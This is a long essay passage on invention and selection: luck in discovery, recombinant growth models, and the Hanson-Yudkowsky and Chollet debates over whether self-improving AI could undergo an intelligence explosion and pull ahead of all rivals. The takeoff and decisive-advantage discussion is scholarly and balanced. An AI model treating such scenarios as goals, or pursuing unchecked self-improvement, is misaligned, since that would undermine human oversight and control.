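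The Wright brothers needed far fewer trials. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted, and this surprise led them to distrust the tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tried up to 200 model wings in it and measured a few dozen in detail. They were selecting for lift and low drag, but they also learned from each measurement how lift changed with the wing's shape, which helped them choose the next model. Their method of steering began with a lucky accident. While handling an empty cardboard box in his bicycle shop, Wilbur noticed that it twisted without losing its stiffness, and he realised that a pair of wings could do the same. He made the connection because he was already looking for a way to balance an aircraft.

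Wings, filaments and catalysts are not equally hard to find, so the number of trials each took doesn't measure the inventors' skill. The numbers do fit the forty-switches example, in which a search needs fewer trials when each failure shows which direction to try next.

Penicillin is the standard example of luck. In 1928 a stray mould spore landed in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes, and the bacteria around it died. *Scientific Creativity* uses the case to illustrate a formal definition of a serendipitous find, which is one that turns out to be very useful despite zero chance of anybody producing it deliberately and zero prior reason to expect it to be useful. It sets the prior reason at zero for penicillin because nobody then knew that moulds could kill bacteria.

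However, *The virtue of innovation* reports that John Burdon Sanderson and Joseph Lister had each seen *Penicillium* moulds hold back bacteria 58 years earlier. A book with a 60-page section on such effects had also just come out. Yaqub (2016) recounts in *Serendipity* that a drop from Fleming's runny nose had once fallen on a dish and dissolved some of the bacteria. This led him to lysozyme, a natural antibacterial substance, and made him alert to similar effects. So although the spore was an accident, Fleming's discovery, the best-known lucky find in medicine, does not meet the strict definition of one.

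When Fleming discovered penicillin, it was a long way from being a drug. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed an effective production process more than ten years later. Another accident followed when Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, noticed a yellow mould on a rotting cantaloupe in a fruit market. The mould was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's strain. We can't know how many trials penicillin took, because bacteriologists didn't count the mouldy dishes they had thrown away.

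### Counting the lucky finds

A few famous cases can support almost any view of luck, so some researchers have tried to count how often chance plays a part. *Scientific Creativity* cites analyses in which about 25% of scientific discoveries depended on chance in some significant way. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that serendipity helped in the development of 24% of the drugs on the market. The figures are close, but "helped" and "depended on" are different tests, and neither measures how much a discovery also depended on the planned work around it.

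López-Muñoz and colleagues themselves went back to the original papers and company documents on 20 newer antidepressants. They sorted the drugs by whether luck played a part in the initial find, in a later one, in both or in neither:

| Pattern | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Luck throughout | 0 |
| A lucky find, then planned development | 1 (moclobemide) |
| Planned development, then a lucky find | 1 (esketamine) |
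| No luck at any stage | 18 |

Chemists made moclobemide to lower blood fats. It failed, but rat studies then showed that it blocked an enzyme connected with depression. Esketamine is a form of the anaesthetic ketamine, whose effect on mood came to light among people using it illegally. Fluoxetine (Prozac) is the typical case. In 1971 a team set out to find a molecule that would raise levels of the brain chemical serotonin without the side effects of older drugs, and in 1972 it picked the best of 55 related compounds.

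By contrast, López-Muñoz and colleagues found in earlier work that luck contributed to the discovery of most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s, including the first antidepressants. The two groups are not independent, because planned searches explored a region that researchers had first found by luck. The contrast therefore doesn't show that rational design has replaced luck. The fluoxetine team was looking for a serotonin drug because of research on how imipramine worked, and imipramine was a failed treatment for schizophrenia that happened to relieve depression.

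The choice of drugs matters too, because the list includes only those that ended up as antidepressants. It leaves out atomoxetine, which began as an antidepressant but turned out to work better for attention-deficit disorder, although a count of serendipity should include such surprises. It also leaves out the thousands of compounds that never reached the market.

Yaqub approached the question from the other side and collected finds that people had called serendipitous. He assembled 118 examples, mainly from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, and sorted them by what the researchers were looking for and what they found:

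| Was there a specific goal? | What the find solved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear's heat-resistant rubber, after a mixture touched a hot stove |
| Yes | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| No | A problem people already had | Laughing gas as an anaesthetic, after a man under its influence hurt his leg and felt no pain |
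| No | A problem that came up later | Safety glass, after a dropped flask cracked but kept its shape |

In the first two rows, the people who got lucky were already searching hard for something. The table can't show how common serendipity is, since a find entered the collection only if somebody had called it lucky. Yaqub also warns that many of the anecdotes may be exaggerated or untrue, and that he did not verify them.

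He describes how accounts of research can both understate and overstate luck. Scientific papers hide luck by leaving out dead ends and presenting the work as a tidy sequence of steps. Researchers may also fear that a lucky find will look undeserved. Other finds may look like surprises only because the grant proposal mentioned just one of several aims. Some finds are never recorded. A student named Scott observed that a secretion of the pancreas controls sugar in the body, but his supervisor dismissed the idea and edited the article before it appeared.

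Several of Yaqub's examples suggest that noticing is scarcer than luck, because many people had the same lucky chance and only one recognised it. About 500 people heard William Ramsay lecture on his newly discovered gases and saw them glow when he passed electricity through them. Only Georges Claude saw that the glow could be used in a commercial lamp, the neon light. Many scientists had operated on African frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed that their skin contains a substance that kills microbes.

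Kruel suggests that the noisiness of the human brain may help people discover things by distracting them from the obvious path, and an example from biology supports this. Biologists who carefully measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light always worked under the same lighting, so they missed that daylight changes the result. Two less tidy experimenters discovered this because they sometimes left their dishes near a window. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness". The biologist Salvador Luria added that sloppiness helps only if the experimenter knows what was untidy and can trace an odd result to its cause.

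### Inventing the same thing twice

People have independently made many of the same discoveries and inventions, which would seldom happen if each depended on one person's rare luck. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Joseph Swan made carbon-filament lamps in England while Thomas Edison was making them in the United States. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

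*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't need a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a specific neuron. It also attributes most large leaps to serendipity and to new combinations of existing ideas. These claims are compatible. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain discovery in a given decade. Whoever makes it will have been very lucky, but the chance that somebody does is about 63%, and the chance that at least two do is about 26%. With 5,000 researchers, these figures rise to 99% and 96%.

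So a society can rely on discoveries that no individual could count on. This considerably weakens Kruel's remark that geniuses like Einstein were lucky to be born when the time was ripe. If the time was ripe, somebody else would probably have made the same discoveries. But adding more searchers doesn't always work. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that parallel searches achieve little when they all start far from the target. Repeated inventions suggest that the inventors started close, because the components already existed. Edison and Swan, for example, both needed the much better vacuum pumps of the 1860s and 1870s.

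The lists of repeated inventions are also selective. A researcher who hears that a rival has succeeded will usually stop, so many near-repeats go unrecorded. A loose enough description makes any two inventions look the same, and Yaqub mentions a suggestion that some repeats result from how scientists settle disputes over who came first. Most importantly, the lists cannot include discoveries that nobody has made. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that many discoveries were within reach once their components existed, but it doesn't show whether the next ones are closer together or further apart, which is what Kruel's condition is about.

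### Which components to collect

If an inventor's components determine what they can make, choosing components well can improve the odds. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) studied this choice using three data sets: 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. It defines a component as useful to the extent that it increases the number of products one can make.

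The ranking of ingredients changes as the collection grows. A cook with a third of the ingredients can make 89 recipes that use cocoa and 43 that use cayenne. With all the ingredients, the cook can make 4,801 that use cocoa and 7,950 that use cayenne. Recipes with cayenne tend to be more complicated, averaging 10.6 ingredients against 7.2 for those with cocoa, and a cook with few ingredients usually lacks something they need.

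Fink and colleagues prove a rule that makes such changes partly predictable. Let u(n, c) be the average number of products with exactly c components that contain a given component, when the inventor owns n components in all. Then

u(n, c) × n ÷ C(n, c) stays constant as n grows,

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c components out of n. In other words, the share of c-component combinations that work stays the same on average, while the number of combinations grows. When n is large, multiplying it by x multiplies u(n, c) by about x^(c − 1). Tripling the kitchen therefore triples the two-ingredient recipes that contain cocoa, but multiplies the five-ingredient ones by 81.

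An inventor can use this rule to forecast from what is already in the cupboard. Applied to the small kitchen, it predicts 1,485 cocoa recipes and 3,569 cayenne recipes for the large one. Both forecasts are far too low, but they rank the two ingredients correctly. The correct ranking depends on a single cayenne recipe with eight ingredients, which contributes 3^7, or 2,187, to the forecast. Without it, the cayenne forecast would be 1,382, just below cocoa's.

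A short-sighted inventor always acquires the component that adds the most products now, while a far-sighted one acquires those that will be most useful in a larger collection. Both strategies did better than acquiring components in an arbitrary order. For words, the two hardly differed. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy led by a factor of two at first and later trailed by the same factor. For software, it led by a factor of ten before falling behind. The gap was widest where some components belong to simple products and others to very complex ones. Fink and colleagues conclude that a new firm with little money should seek quick returns, while one that can survive a period of low returns should invest in components that pay off later.

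They also offer an explanation of serendipity. A part that seemed useless for years becomes valuable once the other parts it needs are available, which looks like luck to anyone who did not foresee it. Some of the luck in histories of invention may be of this kind, and a better forecaster would replace part of it with planning.

The result also bears on the premise that useful combinations become rarer. Tripling the ingredients multiplied the number of recipes by about 95, and the share of combinations that work did not fall at any given level of complexity. This is true by construction, though, because all the recipes were in the database from the start. The model shows how foresight enlarges the set of things one could make, but it counts a recipe as found as soon as its ingredients are available, so it leaves out the work of finding recipes, including trying combinations that fail.

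### Where accident ends and selection begins

*Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014) quotes a definition that fits most of these cases: "Chance is an event while serendipity is a capability". Chance supplies a candidate, such as a spore, a burst tube or a twisted box. Recognising, keeping and refining it is selection, and the inventors who did this mostly had a goal, a test or unusual knowledge that others lacked. Kruel is right that luck has played a part throughout the history of invention, but this does not make human inventors equivalent to evolution, which can't recognise a solution to a problem it was not already selecting for.

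The line between accident and selection is blurry, partly because it depends on how much of the history one considers. Goodyear was careless when he let his rubber touch the stove, but that accident was also one more trial in the ten years he had spent trying to make rubber withstand heat. Inventors also influence which accidents can happen to them. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, but he was working in a sugar research programme that a sugar importer funded. Mittasch could not know which mixture would work best, but he had chosen a kind of mixture in which a lucky result was likely.

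The hardest cases to classify are those in which the goal changed. A laboratory that kept only compounds that lower blood fats would have thrown moclobemide away. The chemists who made it had to see that a compound that failed their own test had passed one they had not been using. This is the strongest part of Kruel's argument, because nobody can write a test in advance for something nobody has thought of. But people who know more can recognise more, and the knowledge can be spread across several people. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not explain a faint noise in their radio antenna until they contacted other physicists and learned that it was radiation left over from the early universe, which George Gamow had predicted two decades before.

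## Can tools that improve tools take off on their own?

Better instruments help inventors recognise good designs and build the next instruments. Such feedback loops are common throughout technology. A loop keeps accelerating without outside help only if every step in it is strong enough, including the choice of which changes to keep. Until recently, people always made that choice, and the loops produced steady growth rather than a runaway. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think the human step held the loops back. Their critics think other weak steps would hold them back if people no longer made the choice.

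### Hanson's imaginary company

The economist Robin Hanson raised the question in November 2008, in a blog debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.) He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Lathes aid drills, for example, and drills may aid lathes. Aid can also run in a longer circle through many types of tool. If the circle is short and each tool strongly aids the next, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Storms usually run out soon, and he counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

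He then imagines a company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for millions to push a promising set of tools through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents but will keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It plans to keep improving its tools in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asks what evidence would convince you that UberTool has even that tiny chance.

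The plan works only if the tools keep improving one another and the company stays ahead of everyone else. The first can happen without the second. Hanson points out that farming and industry changed the world without leaving one winner, and he attributes this mainly to how easily information leaked. Yudkowsky's first answer was that UberTool would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard.

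Hanson's definition of aid also assumes selection, since "improving" a tool requires someone who can tell when it has improved. A drill that makes a hundred experimental lathe parts a day is little help if nobody can tell which are better.

### The strength of a loop

Suppose a workshop makes cutting tools, lathes and motors, each of which helps to improve the next. The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage gain in one tool that results from a 1% gain in another. Cutters that are 1% better make the lathes 1.2% better, a 1% gain in lathes makes the motors 1.5% better, and a 1% gain in motors makes the cutters 0.8% better. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its links:

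1.2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.44

A 1% improvement in the cutters therefore leads to further improvements of 1.44%, then about 2.1%, then 3%. The gains grow each time around the loop as long as the links stay as strong.

Now suppose that better motors hardly improve the cutters, because a cutter's quality depends mostly on its steel, so this link is only 0.1. The product of the three links falls to 0.18. The original 1% improvement comes back as 0.18%, then 0.03%, and the total over all rounds is about 1.22%. Doubling the lathe link raises this total only to 1.56%. With one link at 0.1, the gains would grow only if the product of the other two were more than 10, and it is currently 1.8.

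A weak loop still helps. If engineers add a 1% improvement from outside every year, the workshop improves by 1.22% every year. But the loop only amplifies their effort, so progress stops when they stop working.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example from software. An optimising compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. If each round gains a fifth as much as the one before, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and levels off at 25%.

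A loop's strength determines whether gains grow, and the time each circuit takes affects how fast they grow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to give an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky says he does not mean that AI can be expected to behave like uranium.

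The weak-link problem has a direct counterpart in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes sceptics' view that researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing power. If so, AI systems that think up ideas faster would not speed up the testing, which would remain the weak link.

### Engelbart's attempt

Hanson thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to make people better at solving problems. He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with precise notation and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in Nielsen's 2015 discussion-group slides). His team would use its tools to develop better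 tools.

The team built many of the tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated them to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He gave the first public showing of a mouse, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked documents that now make up the web). But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Engelbart had expected the process to go far, though he had never suggested that it might take over the world.

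According to Hanson, Engelbart's tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need a few key ideas and then "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of builders and users. For example, one designer can think of moving text with a mouse, but it may take many users to discover that the pointer is hard to see or that people keep deleting things by accident. On this account, the community does much of the selecting among possible improvements, and a company that improves its tools in private loses that help.

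Engelbart's case is a limited test of UberTool because it is a single project, and losing its funding would have stopped a self-improvement loop whether it was strong or weak. Engelbart also shared his inventions, so his experience doesn't show what a secretive company could do. Hanson gives no figures for how much faster the team improved its tools while it had both the tools and the money, which would be the most relevant evidence.

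Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart would have failed had he tried to get far ahead of the world, but he emphasises a different obstacle. Engelbart's tools helped people handle text and symbols, but the hard part of inventing took place in their brains, which stayed the same. Suppose Engelbart expected a 20% productivity gain from replacing the typewriter, but overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with it. The real gain would be 2%. The tools would have helped just as little with the thinking needed to invent the next tool.

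Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computer tools have raised office workers' productivity by just 10% since 1950, even when the work is creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only the gains people can reinvest in making still better tools matter, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind today if nobody had invented the mouse. Neither had measurements of how much computer tools help people make better ones.

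Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on a second weakness, which is that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making itself 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Hanson made much the same point about the community, but the two drew different conclusions. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI would be so much more independent than a team with self-improving tools. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart depended on outsiders because the work took a great deal of human labour that nobody could automate, and that an AI able to do that labour itself would not have this problem. He added that things might have gone very differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

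### Levels that stay the same

Yudkowsky generalises from Engelbart to the whole history of life. He distinguishes the products of any optimising process from the part that does the optimising, and calls that part a protected level if the products do not change it.

Yudkowsky's first example is evolution. Each new adaptation opens the way to others, so living things build on their own complexity, but the process of mutation, inheritance and selection mostly stays the same. A few developments, such as DNA, cells and sexual reproduction, changed the process itself. He thinks it is no accident that biologists divide the history of life into eras at these points.

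The human brain is the second. Scientific discoveries build on earlier ones, but the brains making them have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method improve how people think only to a limited extent. The first person to invent Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, "did not become a Bayesian", as he puts it, because knowing the rule did not rewire the brain to follow it. He compares such progress to jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger.

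A self-rewriting AI would be different. Suppose programmers give it the ordinary programming task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it finds one, it can use the method in its own memory, which will make it better at the next task too. The machine's basic instructions and the laws of physics would stay the same, but they don't do the optimising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system, so the AI doesn't have to edit its own files.

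Hanson questioned whether this distinction deserves so much weight. Many important innovations have expanded what people can deliberately change, and each one made further growth possible. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems by means such as technological artefacts. If human problem-solving depends mostly on techne, then it has improved enormously with nearly constant brains, and the protected level did little to limit it. Yudkowsky would answer that growing techne with constant brains produced ordinary economic growth, and that nobody has seen what happens when both improve.

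An AI that could rewrite its own code might still have a protected level. If people had to decide which new version was better, they would be doing some of the optimising, and rewriting the code would not improve their judgment.

### What human evolution can show

Removing the protected level does not guarantee a takeoff, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this need not happen is human evolution. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If selection pressure was roughly constant throughout, the later improvements to the brain do not seem to have been much harder to find than the earlier ones.

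His second argument is about brain size. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability did not need an exponential increase in hardware. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. Brains instead grew as they became more efficient, which suggests that extra thinking remained useful.

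The obvious objection is that evolution was not pushing equally hard. As human ancestors did more with their brains, intelligence may have decided more of the competition between them. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence almost certainly increased, perhaps by a lot. He answers with two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s in a population of N, then

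- its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s
- the time it takes to do so is about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3% has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes 875 generations to do so. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 8,750 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, evolution would have slowed drastically.

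But the formulas describe reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, perhaps the most brilliant mathematician of his time, had only one child. He also concedes that if everyone wanted the cleverest partner, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in reproduction. Evolution could then have continued quickly while each mutation added less and less ability. There is no agreed scale of intelligence to check this against. Yudkowsky says the evidence from throat shapes, tools and campfires looks roughly linear or a bit faster, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

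Another worry is that we could only have evolved on a planet where evolution happened to go well. If many burglars each have five hours to open five very difficult locks, the few who succeed will have opened every lock surprisingly fast, so their times are a poor guide to how hard the locks were. Yudkowsky replies that the last few million years are too short a part of Earth's history to contain an evolutionary step as difficult as those locks. One may have occurred much earlier, before anything like a mouse evolved.

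Suppose we accept that equal steps in intelligence cost evolution about equal amounts of optimisation. This still doesn't settle how fast an AI would improve itself, which also depends on how much better it gets at self-improvement as its intelligence rises. The following table assumes equal costs and sets the first doubling of intelligence at 12 months:

| When intelligence doubles, the power to improve it... | Months for successive doublings | Growth |
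|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 12, 24, 48, 96 | linear |
| rises by 41% | 12, 17, 24, 34 | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| doubles | 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
| quadruples | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | infinite within 24 months |

The first row is Yudkowsky's picture of evolution, in which smarter animals did not make natural selection any more effective. Because that feedback was missing, we can't learn from fossils which row would apply to an AI. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving system should almost always stall or shoot upwards, with only a narrow range in between. Under the table's assumptions, however, a wide range of feedback strengths produces growth that does neither. He could reply that even exponential growth would overwhelm people if each doubling took a day, but the doubling time depends on the length of the cycle, which we can't learn from the human past either.

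The relative difficulty of the stages may also differ between engineers and evolution. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find every stage easier than evolution did, because they can aim for designs such as the wheel that have few useful intermediate forms. But they may not find every stage equally easy. It could take engineers 80 years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans. Yudkowsky admits that this is possible, but he would be astonished, since the two brains have most of their structure in common. The evolutionary record gives fairly good reason to doubt that improvement becomes exponentially harder at some point below the human level. There is no such record above that level, so the case there rests on Yudkowsky's argument that there is no known reason for the difficulty to jump at that point.

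### Old trends or new mechanisms

Hanson's objection to this use of history is mostly about method. He argues that new concepts are easy to invent, so we should first test them on familiar cases where we can check the results. Yudkowsky's concepts of optimisation power and protected levels had not passed such a test when he applied them to machines that nobody had built. Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting an event from the record of similar events and ignoring its special features. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year.

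Hanson looked at four earlier transitions, the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster era of growth. He predicted from these that another might come within about a century and take a few years at most, after which the economy would double once a week to once a month. Most sceptics would not accept so dramatic a forecast. Four events are very few to base a forecast on, and the result depends on which events one counts as similar. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether one AI or project could race ahead of all the others, and Hanson expected gains to spread through the whole economy.

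Yudkowsky's reply draws on the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a historical pattern may break when the conditions behind it change. For example, human engineers doubled computing speed every 18 months while their own brains ran at a constant speed. If the engineers were programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these figures, but he thinks it equally unreasonable to expect engineers a million times as fast to keep to the old schedule.

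That is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but it doesn't establish a new one. Engineers who think faster must still wait for factories and experiments, and the next chips may be harder to design. Predicting the new trend requires knowing how strong these links are, and neither man knew that in 2008.

They also disagreed about why some groups pull ahead. Hanson listed conditions that affect the gap between competitors. It tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if it depends on many small ones or if rivals can copy each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that China can grow faster than Australia because it imports knowledge that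 others have already produced, whereas chimpanzees fell further behind humans because they could not import human genes. Whether a leading AI project would pull ahead as humans did depends on how easily rivals could use its discoveries.

### Is civilisation already the loop?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He describes the idea he opposes much as Good did, as AI that designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. He replies that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, in its books, machines and institutions. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years, and he says progress has been roughly linear. Science, for instance, uses exponentially growing resources to keep up a steady output.

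Chollet gives other examples of self-improving loops. Better manufacturing robots build better robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can make more money. None of these loops led to explosive growth. He argues that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks or counteract the improvement, and that smarter AI researchers would run into this too. He even claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI.

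Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He points out that world economic output has grown exponentially, so feedback can produce faster than linear growth. This defeats Chollet's general claim that such loops never grow exponentially in practice. Economic growth is not good evidence about science, though, because output also grows when there are more workers and machines. Exponential growth is also not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy and does not expect a single AI to have the same problem.

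He also says that loops differ so much in speed that we can learn little about a fast one from the slow ones around us. He answers Chollet's claim about brains with a thought experiment. Imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have ordinary computers and cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that their progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would often have to wait for the computers. If the elasticity is constant over the whole range, it is about 0.57, so a 1% gain in thinking speed would speed up research by a little over half a per cent. If he is right, human brains are a bottleneck, but the elasticity is still well below 1. In a loop that ran through thinking speed alone, a 1% gain in research would have to raise thinking speed by about 1.8% to keep the gains from shrinking.

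MIRI's reply relies heavily on examples from board games. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed everything that people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky sees no clear reason why a more general program couldn't do the same with reasoning or scientific research. One possible reason is that the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, which gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect and almost effortless test of every change, while scientific research has no such test. In another example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were choosing their moves together online. This shows that large groups can combine their intelligence badly, but the small improvements that Hanson had in mind don't need one coherent plan, as a chess game does.

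### Who chooses the next tool?

These arguments depend on different assumptions about where selection happens. Hanson assumes that it is spread across society, among users who find faults, builders who fix them and customers who choose between products. A small team with excellent tools can therefore still lack most of the information it needs to improve them. Chollet goes further and treats the whole environment as part of the intelligence that selects. Yudkowsky assumes that the most important selection happens inside a mind, which rejects nearly all bad designs before anyone builds them. If he is right, an AI that improved its own judgment would improve the most important part of selection, and by thinking harder it could make up for much of what it lacks without a community of users, builders and customers.

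The search-space argument depends on how much of this selecting an AI could do without waiting for the rest of the world, which probably varies by task. A program can check by itself whether a new sorting routine is faster, but finding out whether office workers will like a new text editor requires people to try it.

The growth of computing since 1968 partly vindicates Engelbart. The mouse, email and hypertext spread across the world, and by 2013 a leading processor had over two billion transistors, too many for engineers to design without computers. This fits Hanson's account best, since a huge number of people and companies made the improvements, and no closed team captured most of them. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's account. He calls it a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth, as one would expect while human brains did the hard part.

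Chip design is a somewhat sharper test, because computers did more and more of the work while the doubling time stayed at roughly 18 months. If computers had helped a lot, and each doubling had been no harder than the last, the doublings should have come faster and faster. So either computers helped little or the work became harder about as fast as the tools improved. Yudkowsky adds that the difficulty is hard to observe, and that the chip maker Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to the expected pace.

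None of this shows what happens once people stop doing most of the selecting. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still presents the subject as a dispute between Yudkowsky's side and Chollet's, but AI systems now do part of the research, so researchers can measure how strong the links are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster.

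## What happens when ideas multiply faster than they can be tested?

If inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, every success gives them another idea to combine with the rest. The number of untried combinations soon outgrows anyone's capacity to test them. From then on, the pace of invention depends on how many tests people can run and how well they choose what to test. Economists have built several growth models on this idea, which produce steady growth, a slowdown or an explosion depending on what they assume about selection.

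### Twenty ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to plant breeding at an agricultural research station, where existing varieties are crossed to make new ones. In his model, an inventor pairs two old ideas, and a pair that works becomes a new idea that can be paired with others.

A small example shows how fast this grows. Twenty ideas can form 190 different pairs. Suppose the inventors test them all and a tenth succeed, which gives them 19 new ideas. In each later round they test every pair they have not yet tried, and again a tenth succeed:

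| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 2 | 39 | 551 | 55 |
| 3 | 94 | 3,630 | 363 |
| 4 | 457 | 99,825 | 9,982 |

The stock of ideas nearly doubles in the first round and grows 23-fold in the fourth. The inventors never get better at choosing, but so far they can run as many tests as they like.

Now suppose the inventors can run only 500 tests a round. The first round goes as before. In the second they have 551 untried pairs, test 500 of them and find 50 new ideas, and they find 50 in every round after that. After ten rounds they have 489 ideas and more than 114,000 untried pairs. The backlog keeps growing, but it no longer affects how fast they find new ideas. Weitzman's main point is that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in our ability to generate ideas than in our ability to process them into usable form.

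If the inventors learn to choose better and a fifth of their tests succeed, they find 100 ideas a round instead of 50. If this improvement happens only once, growth is faster but still linear. If the success rate instead keeps rising, by 5% of its value each round, they find 50 ideas, then 52.5, then about 55, and the number found per round doubles about every 14 rounds.

The success rate can improve only until all 500 tests succeed. Starting from one in ten, it would reach that limit after about 47 rounds. If only one pair in a million worked at the start, the rate could double almost 20 times before reaching the limit. The rarity of useful designs is an obstacle in the search-space argument, but it also leaves more room for selection to improve the success rate.

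The capacity to test can grow too. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economists' models of invention, explains that in Weitzman's model people can spend part of what their ideas earn on more research. Suppose each idea pays for one test a round, and one test in ten yields a new idea. Twenty ideas then pay for 20 tests, which yield two more ideas, so the stock grows by 10% a round. Doubling the success rate permanently raises the growth rate to 20%, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

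*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also gives an idea of how suddenly the limit arrives. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs work and that each test costs $1 million. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research, it could have run 21 million tests in a year. In the fifth round there are 1.6 million new pairs, which the country could test for less than a tenth of its output. In the sixth there are 153 million, and testing them all would cost about seven times its output.

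In Weitzman's model, growth can also stop if ideas become harder to combine as the stock grows, or become infinite if they become easier to combine. This is close to the strong reading of the search-space argument, in which the outcome depends entirely on whether the search improves faster than its task gets harder. We can't tell from the model which case we are in.

### When every combination gets its chance

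The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a paper of which Kauffman is a co-author, turned this into an equation for M, the number of different goods in an economy:

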